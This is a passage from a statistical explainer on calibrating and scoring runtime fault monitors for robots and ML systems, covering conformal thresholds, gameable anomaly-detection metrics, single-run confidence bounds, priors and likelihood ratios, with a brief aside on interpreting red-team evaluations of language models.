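The ranking argument also works for missed faults if the team has faulty runs to rank. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used it for a system that warns drivers of imminent danger and for a robot that grasps objects. To apply it to a monitor's scores, the team records the highest score that each of m faulty runs reaches while an alarm would still be useful, then sets the threshold just below the lowest of these peaks. The monitor then misses a new faulty run only if that run has the lowest peak of all m + 1, which has probability at most 1/(m + 1).

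Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% therefore takes at least 19 faulty runs. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30, and most of their experiments used about 50 unsafe examples. With only 19, the threshold must be low enough to catch the faintest recorded fault. If that fault is very faint, ordinary windows may exceed the threshold too. With a larger set, the team can ignore the faintest one or two faults. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their setups.

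They also prove that any method based on ranks, given m unsafe examples and a guaranteed miss rate of ε, has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (m + 1)ε. For a miss rate of 5%, a method with nine unsafe examples would raise false alarms in at least half of all safe situations, and a method with one example would do so in at least 90%. The invented team has one run with a dragging brake. If it set the threshold from that run, it could guarantee only that the monitor would miss at most half of such faults, and it would have no run left for testing.

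As with false alarms, the guarantee is an average over the data the team might have collected. Luo and colleagues point out that it also allows misses to cluster. They argue that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring, since many of its vehicles could fail to warn at once.

The usual alternative is to estimate the miss rate of a fixed threshold and add a safety margin. Luo and colleagues show that this takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², while the conformal method needs 1/ε. Their formula gives about 600 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence. This comparison overstates the conformal method's advantage, because the formula doesn't account for how rare misses are. 59 independent faulty runs would also be enough for 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that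 gave 59 calibration runs, provided the team sets the threshold below the lowest peak among those faulty runs.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, wanted a guarantee that holds for the particular data a team has, with a stated confidence. They note that conformal prediction doesn't generally provide one. Their method trains a failure predictor for a drone that avoids obstacles or an arm that grasps objects, using examples of both success and failure. It rests on PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory bounds the error of a predictor that the team picks at random from a range of candidates, with the better ones more likely. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

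true error ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of independent environments, such as obstacle courses, in which the robot made a run. D measures how far training moved the probabilities assigned to the candidates from the probabilities the team fixed beforehand. The error is the share of runs in which the predictor misses a failure or raises a false alarm. Farid and colleagues also derive separate bounds for the two kinds of error, so a team can put more weight on missed failures.

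The added term is large when N is small. With δ at 5%, it is 84 percentage points for three runs and 17 for 100, even if training changed nothing and D = 0. Reducing the term to five points takes roughly 1,500 runs, and more in practice, because useful training makes D larger than zero. A simulator can supply that many runs, but few field teams could. The advantage over conformal prediction is that the team can use the same runs to train the predictor and calculate the bound, without needing a separate calibration set.

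### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The ranking argument fails when the new run differs from the calibration runs for a reason other than chance. Suppose a wheel bearing on the invented robot wears a little each day and the scores rise as it wears. If that rise exceeds the ordinary variation between days, every new patrol has a higher maximum score than all the calibration runs, and the monitor raises a false alarm every time.

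Longer runs have a milder effect. Suppose the team extends its patrols from 30 minutes to an hour, and each half-hour behaves like a separate run. The comparison is then among five half-hours, three from calibration and two from the new patrol. The highest score falls in the new patrol with probability 2/5, so the false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 40%. Discarding a calibration run because its scores look odd also breaks the assumption, since the team can't discard future patrols that look odd.

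Xu and colleagues set thresholds for their real robot arms under familiar conditions, then changed the conditions. They crumpled the towel at the start and laid a blue spatula beside it, or gave a green towel to a robot trained with white and grey ones. Most of the scoring methods they compared became less accurate, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers suggest that some of these successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed setting worked better, but they require calibration runs for each new setting. In simulation, however, thresholds from the original setting still worked well after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres.

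Even a change of operator can shift the scores. Huang and colleagues compared the robot's own successful runs with demonstrations by the human who had taught it. The typical maximum score in a run was 2.2% to 8.4% lower for the robot. They calibrated on the robot's runs because a threshold based on the human's would have been slightly too high and might have missed some failures. They caution that the guarantee depends on future successful runs being exchangeable with the calibration runs, and their calibration runs came from synthetic tissue and a robot taught by one person.

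### Why one test run cannot check the guarantee

For a guarantee about whole runs, a normal test run gives only one data point, which is whether the monitor raised a false alarm. If the invented team's true false-alarm rate were 25%, a test run would have no false alarm 75% of the time. If the team had been unlucky and the true rate were 63%, this would still happen 37% of the time. A test run without a false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is good.

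In the invented test, the monitor raised a false alarm on three consecutive windows during the 25 normal minutes. One run with a false alarm is unsurprising at a rate of 25% per run, so it doesn't show that the guarantee failed. The monitor correctly passed the other 1,497 normal windows, but this doesn't show that the guarantee held, because the guarantee concerns the share of runs with any false alarm.

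Huang and colleagues had 20 successful test runs for each task, which is better but still not many. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, 20 runs would produce no false alarms 36% of the time. Even at a rate of 10%, this would happen 12% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also pooled the 39 successful runs from each task and randomly divided them 500 times into 19 for calibration and 20 for testing. This shows how much the results depend on which runs set the threshold, but not whether the guarantee will hold in later use, because shuffling makes the runs exchangeable by construction. Unless scores tie, the average false-alarm rate over all possible divisions must equal 5%, even if later operations differ from these runs.

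## Scoring the test run

With the alarm threshold fixed at 7.1, the invented team can compare the monitor's alarms with what happened in the test run. The monitor flagged 270 of the 300 windows with the dragging brake and three of the 1,500 normal ones. Four common scores follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all windows that the monitor classified correctly: 1,767/1,800 = 98.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged windows that were faulty: 270/273 = 98.9%.
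- Recall is the share of faulty windows that the monitor flagged: 270/300 = 90%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 270/(2 × 270 + 3 + 30) = 0.94.

Accuracy is the least useful of the four. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 83.3% on this run, because five out of six windows are normal. If the brake had dragged for only 30 seconds of the half hour, the same monitor would score 98.3%, and its recall would be zero in both cases.

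### Faults, false alarms and delay

Operators respond to alarms rather than individual windows, so the run is scored here by event. The monitor detected the only fault 30 seconds after it began and raised one false alarm in 25 minutes. The three flagged normal windows count as one false alarm because they were consecutive and would have interrupted the patrol once.

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a segment-wise F1 that treats each unbroken stretch of fault as one event and counts it as detected if any alarm overlaps it. On the invented run, one of the two alarms was correct and the monitor detected every fault, so precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.67. The window-based F1 for the same alarms was 0.94.

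Whether 30 seconds is soon enough depends on the robot. Suppose a dragging brake overheats the motor unless the alarm comes within 20 seconds. The alarm then came ten seconds too late, so the test's only fault counts as missed. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 stay the same, because none of them depends on which 30 fault windows the monitor missed. The team has to set the deadline from the robot's engineering before the test. If it sees the delay first, it can pick a deadline that the monitor happens to meet.

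The rule for matching alarms to faults also needs care. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failed run as detected if the detector raises a warning at any step, and uses the first warning as the detection time. This is reasonable when the failure is the outcome of a whole run and has no clear starting point. In the invented run, however, the first warning is the false alarm, which came before anyone touched the brake, so the monitor would appear to have detected the fault before it existed.

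### Point adjustment

In 2018, researchers who monitored web services introduced another scoring rule, called point adjustment. If the monitor flags at least one window of a fault, every window of that fault counts as flagged. They reasoned that one alert is enough for an operator to act on. In the invented run, the rule turns the 30 missed windows into hits, and F1 rises from 0.94 to 600/603 = 0.995.

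The rule would give the same 0.995 to a monitor that raised the same false alarm but flagged only the last second of the five-minute fault. Without the adjustment, its F1 would be 0.007.

A monitor that raises alarms at random can score well with point adjustment. Suppose it flags each window with a probability of 1%, regardless of the sensor readings. If a fault lasts L windows, the chance of flagging at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^L, which is 95% for the 300 windows of the dragging brake. The monitor would also flag about 15 normal windows. If it flags at least one window of the fault, its F1 would be about 0.98 with point adjustment and 0.02 without.

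In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that point adjustment was inflating results on the field's standard datasets. They generated random scores for five public datasets, from two water systems, a set of servers and two NASA spacecraft. The random scores reached an F1 between 0.80 and 0.97 with point adjustment, but only 0.08 to 0.23 without it. With point adjustment, they beat all seven published detectors in the comparison on every dataset except the server data, where the faults were short, averaging 90 time steps, and so gave a random score fewer chances of a hit.

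Kim and colleagues also scored an untrained neural network. On data from a water treatment plant, it reached an F1 of 0.79 without point adjustment, higher than five of the seven published detectors. Any team can run this check with little effort. If an untrained copy of the monitor does about as well on the test run, the fault was easy to spot and the result is weak evidence of what the monitor learned.

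Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kim and colleagues suggest PA%K, which applies the adjustment to a fault only if the monitor flagged more than K% of the fault's windows. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring rules, describes a version that counts a fault as detected only if the monitor flags it within the first k steps. For cases where one warning during the fault is enough, the survey recommends the composite F-score, which combines the share of faults detected with the precision of the unadjusted windows, so that false alarms keep their full weight. The random monitor's composite score on the invented run would be about 0.29.

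| Scoring rule applied to the invented run | F1 or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Windows | 0.94 |
| Events, any alarm during the fault | 0.67 |
| Events, alarm within 20 seconds | 0 |
| Point adjustment | 0.995 |
| Point adjustment, alarm within 20 seconds | 0 |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 0.995 |
| Composite F-score | 0.994 |

All seven values describe the same alarms. A team that picks its rule after seeing them can report almost any result it likes.

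### A stress test of the newer measures

After 2022, many researchers moved from point adjustment to newer measures. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random scores could also do well on these. The main data were 250 recorded series, each with exactly one anomaly, which typically covered 0.34% of the series. For each series, Lyu generated 41 scores with no skill, such as pure noise, randomly placed spikes and random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step.

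Lyu called a measure inflated on a series if the best of N random attempts reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors on that series. A measure was gameable if it was inflated on at least a quarter of the series. N is the number of attempts someone makes before reporting the best one.

| Measure | Inflated at N = 1 | At N = 10 | At N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
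| Area under the ROC curve, three versions | 4–5% | 25–27% | 60–64% |
| PA%K, with K = 20 and K = 50 | 1–2% | 4–8% | 7–14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, two versions | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

None of the newer measures was gameable with a single random attempt. Affiliation F1 became gameable at N = 3, and the three ROC measures between N = 9 and N = 11. The other measures in the table and the ordinary window-based F1 never became gameable on these 250 series; the window-based F1 reached 10% at N = 41. Point adjustment reached about 76%, so affiliation F1, which was meant to improve on it, did worse under repeated attempts.

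Affiliation F1 is easy to inflate because it gives credit for alarms that are merely near the fault in time. A typical random score gets 0.68. Lyu found that a detector could be off by four times the length of the anomaly and still score about as well as the best real detector.

One precision-recall measure, which allows a tolerance zone around each anomaly, looked gameable in 52% of cases. Lyu discounts this result because the real detectors also did badly on those series, typically scoring 0.19, so matching their scores took no luck.

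In other settings, tolerance zones can inflate a detector's score. A popular measure called VUS averages the score over many thresholds and many widths of the zone. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random score's average VUS rose from 0.03 with no zone to 0.16 when the widths ran up to 128 steps. The paper's adaptive version, which widens the zone only where the detector gains more than a random one would, kept the average at 0.04. A tolerance zone makes sense for a fault like the glider's, whose start nobody could date, but the invented team doesn't need one because it knows to the second when it engaged the brake.

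Lyu repeated the test on five more benchmarks. No newer measure was gameable with a single attempt on any of them, but the results for N = 41 varied. There was almost no inflation on the server data, because the real detectors performed too well to be matched by luck. On NAB, even the precision-recall version of VUS became gameable, at 25%. Precision-recall measures are therefore safer, but they can still be gamed on some benchmarks.

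The fifth benchmark, PSM, consists of one series. Lyu used it only qualitatively, "as it cannot support a rate". The rates in the table are shares of series on which a measure was inflated, so with one series the rate can only be 0% or 100%. The invented team's detection rate can also only be 0% or 100%. It is 100% if a 30-second delay is allowed and 0% if the limit is 20 seconds. Confidence bounds can show which true rates are compatible with such a result.

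### Why one fault makes the ROC area unreliable

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect monitor gets 1, and a random one gets 0.5 on average. The area looks like a fair summary of a test run because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

If a random monitor's scores are independent from one window to the next, its area under the ROC curve stays near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for 300 fault windows and 1,500 normal ones. But monitor scores usually drift slowly, and Lyu's most effective random score for the ROC measures was a random walk, which also drifts.

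In the extreme case, a drifting score stays at almost the same level throughout the fault. The area then equals the share of normal windows below that level, which is in effect the rank of a single random draw and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A meaningless score would have a 10% chance of reaching an area of 0.9 or more on one attempt, and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten. If several faults were spread over the run, lucky and unlucky levels would average out. Lyu points out that with one fault, the effective number of positive examples is one segment, however many windows it contains.

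Precision-recall measures are harder to inflate by luck when faults are rare. A random score might happen to reach an ROC area of 0.9, with a tenth of the normal windows scoring above the whole fault. If faults make up 0.34% of the record, as in Lyu's main data, those normal windows far outnumber the fault windows, and the area under the precision-recall curve is only about 0.03. In the invented run, where a sixth of the windows are faulty, the same luck gives 0.67. A team that induces a long fault in a short run therefore loses most of this protection.

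A monitor's score can also rise during the fault for an unrelated reason. The invented team engaged the brake after 25 minutes, so a timer set to 25 minutes would have flagged every fault window and no normal one, giving perfect results on every measure above. Battery charge and motor temperature also change steadily during a patrol, and a monitor could respond to those instead of the brake.

*EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early warning in robot failure detection, examines how well monitors can score from elapsed time alone. It cites an earlier experiment in which a simple counter of the robot's progress separated failed from successful runs perfectly, with an ROC area of 1.000. Limiting monitors to the early part of each run, as a control in the same experiment, cut another monitor's area from 0.979 to 0.637. The remedy is to compare runs over the same stretch of time. The invented team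 can't do this with one run, but it could at least have chosen the moment of the fault at random and checked whether scores rose late in its three normal calibration runs.

### How a test run becomes tuning data

Lyu's N is the number of random attempts, but a team with a real monitor also makes an attempt each time it uses the test result to choose between options.

The threshold is the easiest option to adjust. Suppose the three false-alarm windows peaked at 7.3 and the 270 flagged fault windows all scored above 8. Raising the threshold from 7.1 to 7.5 would remove the false alarm and still flag all 270 fault windows, so the team could report one fault detected out of one and no false alarms. But the team would have chosen 7.5 to fit this patrol and would not have tested it on any other run.

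Kim and colleagues observe that researchers often set the thresholds for existing detectors after examining the test data or by picking the threshold with the best F1. They did the same in their own comparison, and Lyu gave every detector the best of 15 thresholds. This is defensible when the aim is to compare detectors or expose a weak measure, since every detector gets the same advantage, but the resulting scores overestimate performance in use.

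A threshold can depend on the test run even if nobody looks at the labels. *RATFM* (2025), which studies a detector built from a large pretrained model, follows earlier work in setting the threshold at the mean of the test scores plus three standard deviations. A robot can't apply that rule during a patrol, because the mean isn't known until the patrol is over. The rule also limits how many windows can be flagged, because at most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie that far above the mean. In the invented run, it could flag at most 180 of the 1,800 windows, so even a perfect monitor would miss at least 120 of the 300 fault windows.

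Choosing among threshold rules has a similar effect. Römer and colleagues compared three rules and, for their main results, reported the best-performing one for each method. They disclose this and show the alternatives in an appendix, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

A team can also choose among monitors trained with different random seeds. The seed sets a neural network's starting weights, so each seed gives a slightly different monitor. Suppose the invented team trained ten monitors, each with an even chance of catching a dragging brake in time. If their results were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. With three monitors, it would be 87.5%. Monitors tested on the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so the real effect is smaller, but "one fault detected out of one" is still much weaker evidence if it describes the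 best of ten. The same applies to picking the best of ten different designs.

Lyu recommends reporting a single attempt or disclosing N. The invented team could also make its choices using other data. Its calibration runs would show which monitor raises the fewest false alarms, but they contain no faults, so they can't show which one best detects a dragging brake. To compare detection, the team would need a second faulty run, real or simulated. Without one, it can report all ten results. If six of the ten monitors caught the fault, readers learn how much the training depends on luck, though all six detected the same dragging brake.

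### What the monitor is worth to the whole machine

All the scores so far treat a false alarm as an error of fixed size, but its cost depends on what the machine does next. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that take this into account:

- Safety gain is the amount of danger that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place.
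- Availability cost is the useful work that the machine loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger without a monitor. In the simplest version, each measure is a share of all the cases tested, so the availability cost of the invented monitor is 3 windows out of 1,800, or 0.2%. But if an alarm keeps the robot waiting ten minutes for an operator, the one false alarm takes up a third of the half-hour patrol.

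Guerin and colleagues show how large this difference can be. They simulated a street scene in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and ran it 53 times with different disturbances to the camera image, such as smoke, rain or sun flare. The car's monitor triggered emergency braking when it classified the images or the pedestrian detector's output as unreliable. The monitor looked good when scored image by image. It caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065.

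They then scored the same simulations by collisions and driving time. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented half of these collisions and cut driving time by 80%. An emergency stop ended the simulated drive, so one needless alarm early in a run could eliminate all the remaining driving time.

A needless alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing spots for a drone. If the monitor rejected every spot, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. As a result, the monitor's safety gain fell from 0.805 when scored by spot to 0.108 when scored by where the drone came down.

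### The landing study

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues applied the three measures to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits of a normal approach. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is unusual. The third rejects images when values inside the network differ from those seen in correct detections.

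The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the team had used for training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Approach limits | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
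| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors but also rejected 31.1% of all images needlessly. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would give a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the 0.097 they achieved. The monitors for approach limits and image properties were each barely better than random rejection. The monitor of internal values did best, with nearly twice the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

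The team also tested two of the monitors on artificially degraded images. With medium blur, the monitor of image properties left no residual hazard because it rejected every image, including the 57.9% on which the network was right.

The reliability of these figures depends on how many independent approaches the 2,212 images represent. Dario and colleagues score each image as if it were independent of the others. Yet when they divided their training data, they kept all images of a runway together because they were too similar to split between training and validation. Test images of the same runway are also similar, and there are about 28 per runway.

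The independent unit for a claim about new runways is the runway, and there are 79. The intra-run correlation here is the correlation between images of the same runway. The effective sample size is about 600 if this correlation is 0.1 and about 150 if it is 0.5. Dario and colleagues could estimate the correlation because they have 79 runways, whereas a team with one test run could not. The degraded images bring the total number of images to more than 35,000 but add no new runways.

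Grouping also affects what the residual hazard means to a pilot. With all three monitors in place, 10.5% of the images still contained an error that nobody caught. These errors could all come from about nine runways, leaving the other 70 approaches free of them. If they were spread at random, about 95% of the approaches would include at least one. A count of runways with at least one uncaught error would distinguish between these cases, which an average over images can't do.

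Some claims rest on even fewer units. The 79 runways belong to 40 airports, according to the dataset paper, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), and runways at the same airport share their surroundings. All the synthetic images come from one tool, Google Earth Studio, so a claim about other image sources is based on a sample of one. The dataset's second version, described in *LARD 2.0* (2026), uses five image sources and close to 980 runways, and its developers assign whole airports to either training or testing.

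## Calculating what one test run supports

The monitor in the invented example raised its alarm 30 seconds after the brake began to drag. Suppose that, before the test, the team had set a one-minute deadline for detecting the fault. By that standard, the monitor detected one fault out of one, an observed detection rate of 100%, but its true rate could be far lower.

### The exact bound for one fault

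If the detection rate is p, the probability of k detections in n independent faulty runs is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n−k)!)] × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)

For a lower confidence bound, the team finds the smallest p at which a result at least as good as its own would still have probability α. When the monitor has caught every fault, no result could be better, and the probability of this one is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives

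lower bound = α^(1/n)

With n = 1, the bound is α, which is 5% for 95% confidence. A monitor with a detection rate below 5% could still have caught the dragging brake, but the probability would have been less than 1 in 20.

To see why this is called "95% confidence", suppose many teams each test a monitor on one fault. A team claims a detection rate of at least 5% if its monitor detects the fault, and makes no claim if the monitor misses it. The claim is wrong only if the monitor's true rate is below 5%, and a monitor like that detects its one fault less than 5% of the time.

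The 5% bound is one-sided, which suits a buyer who worries only that the rate may be too low. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so it runs from 2.5% to 100%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the general formulas for this exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which also cover mixtures of hits and misses. If the deadline had been 20 seconds, the monitor would have missed the fault and the interval would have run from 0% to 97.5%, so the intervals for the test's two possible results overlap almost entirely.

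For a single run, the lower bound on the detection rate equals one minus the confidence level. The team can be 80% confident that the rate is at least 20%, 50% confident that it is at least 50%, or 10% confident that it is at least 90%.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, states the same bound in terms of failures. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) with confidence c. For one trial at 95% confidence, this limit is 95%, which corresponds to a detection rate of at least 5%. The framework adds that "a bound is not a measurement". The 5% is the lowest rate reasonably consistent with the result, not an estimate that the monitor catches one fault in 20.

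Common approximations to the confidence interval are unreliable with a single trial. The normal approximation, which works well for large samples, puts the margin of error at 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). When the observed rate p is 100%, this margin is zero, which would wrongly imply that one success proves the monitor is perfect. The Wilson interval, a popular correction for small samples, gives 21% to 100%. This is narrower than the exact interval, but if the monitor's true rate were 20%, the Wilson interval would exclude that rate whenever the monitor detected its one fault, which would happen 20% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports an exact two-sided lower bound of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, so the exact method does give useful bounds once there are enough trials.

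All of these methods assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates failure rates of trained control programs in simulation, satisfies this assumption by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise before each run. A field team can't reset the weather between runs, and *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Correlation doesn't affect the arithmetic for a single test run, but that run still has to be a fair draw from the conditions the claim covers. If the team chose a dry day because the monitor works better on dry floors, even the 5% bound holds only for dry days.

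### Why 300 windows seem to say more

The monitor flagged 270 of the 300 fault windows. If a team treats those windows as independent, it gets an interval of 87% to 93% from the normal approximation, or 86% to 93% from the exact method. Either interval appears far more precise than one of 2.5% to 100%.

The narrow interval ignores the correlation between windows, and it describes the share of windows flagged instead of the detection rate, which can be higher or lower. A monitor that flags 90% of the windows in every fault might catch every fault within seconds, or it might always start flagging too late.

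Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against the compromise of putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, because the exact interval is defined only for a whole number of independent yes-or-no trials. If the 300 windows are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, a team using this compromise could claim two detections out of two and raise the lower bound from 5% to 22%. Kaur instead recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, but that model needs a value for ρ, which a single run can't provide.

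### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution describing what the team believed about the detection rate before the test. The uniform prior gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 1. A monitor with rate p detects a fault with probability p, so after one detection the team multiplies the weight at each rate p by p. A rate of 0.8 then has twice the weight of a rate of 0.4.

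Once rescaled to total 1, the new distribution has density 2p and is known as Beta(2,1). Its mean is 2/3, and the probability that the rate exceeds any value x is 1 − x². Under this distribution, there is a 19% chance that the detection rate is above 0.9 and a 25% chance that it is below 0.5.

This analysis also gives a 95% chance that the rate is above 22%, much higher than the exact bound of 5%. The difference comes from the uniform prior. Before the run, that prior already implied a 95% chance that the rate was above 5% and a 10% chance that it was above 90%.

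A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as *a* earlier detections and *b* earlier misses. After one real detection, the posterior mean is (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so the prior counts as *a* + *b* observations and the test counts as one. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so it contributes two-thirds of the weight.

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after one detection | Chance of a rate above 0.9, before | After |
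|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(1,3) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 10% | 19% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½,½) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 20% | 40% |
| Optimistic, Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 61% | 65% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing in advance, yet the chance of a rate above 0.9 is twice as high with the Jeffreys prior as with the uniform one. With a few dozen faults, the two priors would give nearly the same result. With one fault, a team that reports a Bayesian result has to say where its prior came from and show what other priors would give. Earlier tests of similar monitors could justify an optimistic prior, but the reader should then judge those tests, because they supply most of the evidence.

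### Why a miss usually counts for more than a detection

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses without needing a full prior. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it equals the factor by which the result should multiply the odds between them.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether the monitor is good, with a detection rate of 0.95, or mediocre, with a rate of 0.50. If the monitor detects the problem in the test run, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1 in favour of the good monitor. If it misses, the ratio is 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1 in favour of the mediocre one. A buyer who started with even odds would put the chance of a good monitor at 66% after a detection and 9% after a miss.

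A miss is stronger evidence than a detection because a mediocre monitor detects the fault half the time anyway. Even if a good monitor never missed, a detection would only double the odds that the monitor is good. A miss is rare for a good monitor and common for a mediocre one, so it divides those odds by 10. Outweighing one miss takes four independent detections, because three multiply the odds by 1.9³, or 6.9, and four by 1.9⁴, or 13.

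| Hypotheses compared | A detection favours the higher rate by | A miss favours the lower rate by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.50 and 0.05 | 10 | 1.9 |

With a single test, a miss moves the odds more than a detection does exactly when the two detection rates being compared add up to more than 1. One detection is thus fairly strong evidence against the idea that the monitor is useless. But it gives almost no information about whether the monitor catches 90% or 95% of faults, which a buyer choosing between serious products would want to know.

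Kaur develops the same arithmetic for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a language model into producing harmful output. The paper defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. For the buyer's two hypotheses, a test with one fault has a ceiling of 1.9 for results that point towards safety and 10 for results that point towards danger. Kaur shows that relabelling or aggregating a result afterwards can't raise either ceiling, so turning the team's one detection into a more impressive-looking score adds no evidence.

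Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts to decide whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that. If no prompt produces harmful output, the odds of the higher rate fall to 0.77 times what they were. If exactly one does, the odds rise to 1.54 times what they were, so a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. When harm is more common, a clean result is more surprising under the higher rate and is therefore stronger evidence against it. For 520 prompts, Kaur finds that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%.

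Above that point, Kaur correctly describes a clean result as stronger evidence than a single failure, but at high enough harm rates the failure also favours the lower rate. For example, if the choice is between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts at the higher rate, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. As Kaur acknowledges, one failure stops counting against the model at twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

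A single test can provide much stronger evidence if the hypotheses predict very different results. Kaur imagines a skilled attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 9, as much as they would from about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The attack counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to the previous ones. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

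The invented team could apply this when it chooses its fault. If a good monitor would detect a faintly dragging brake 90% of the time and a mediocre one would detect it 10% of the time, a detection multiplies the odds that the monitor is good rather than mediocre by 9. Detecting a locked wheel, which any monitor would notice, barely changes those odds. The two rates are hard to know. Kaur asks evaluators to measure the attack's success rate on a reference model known to be unsafe, and describes the 90% and 10% as illustrative. If an untrained copy of the team's monitor also detects the fault, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

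The stakes determine how large a shift in the odds is needed. Under Kaur's decision rule, someone who starts with even odds and considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100 to approve, but the team's detection shifts them by a factor of 1.9.

### One false alarm in 25 minutes

The monitor also raised one false alarm during the 25 normal minutes, an observed rate of 2.4 an hour. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, the probability of no false alarm is e^(−μ) and the probability of exactly one is μe^(−μ).

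The exact 95% interval again allows 2.5% for error at each end:

- At the lower limit, one or more false alarms would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 0.025.
- At the upper limit, one or none would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57.

Dividing both limits by 25 minutes gives a range from about 0.06 to 13.4 false alarms an hour. An operator would have to restart the robot about once in 16 hours of patrol at the lower limit and every four or five minutes at the upper limit.

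This interval is wide, but it is still too narrow for a claim about future patrols, because the false-alarm rate probably isn't constant. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm an hour on dry days and 30 an hour on wet days, and half of all days are wet. The long-run average is then 15.5 an hour. About 93% of 25-minute tests on dry days would produce zero or one false alarm, and in both cases the whole interval lies below 15.5. Across dry and wet days together, a 95% interval calculated this way would contain the long-run average only about 29% of the time.

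The Poisson formula accounts for chance within a patrol but not for differences between patrols. A longer test on the same dry day would make the interval more misleading, because it would narrow around the dry-day rate. If the claim is instead about the share of patrols with at least one false alarm, the team has one such patrol out of one, and the exact interval is 2.5% to 100%.

### Comparing two monitors on one fault

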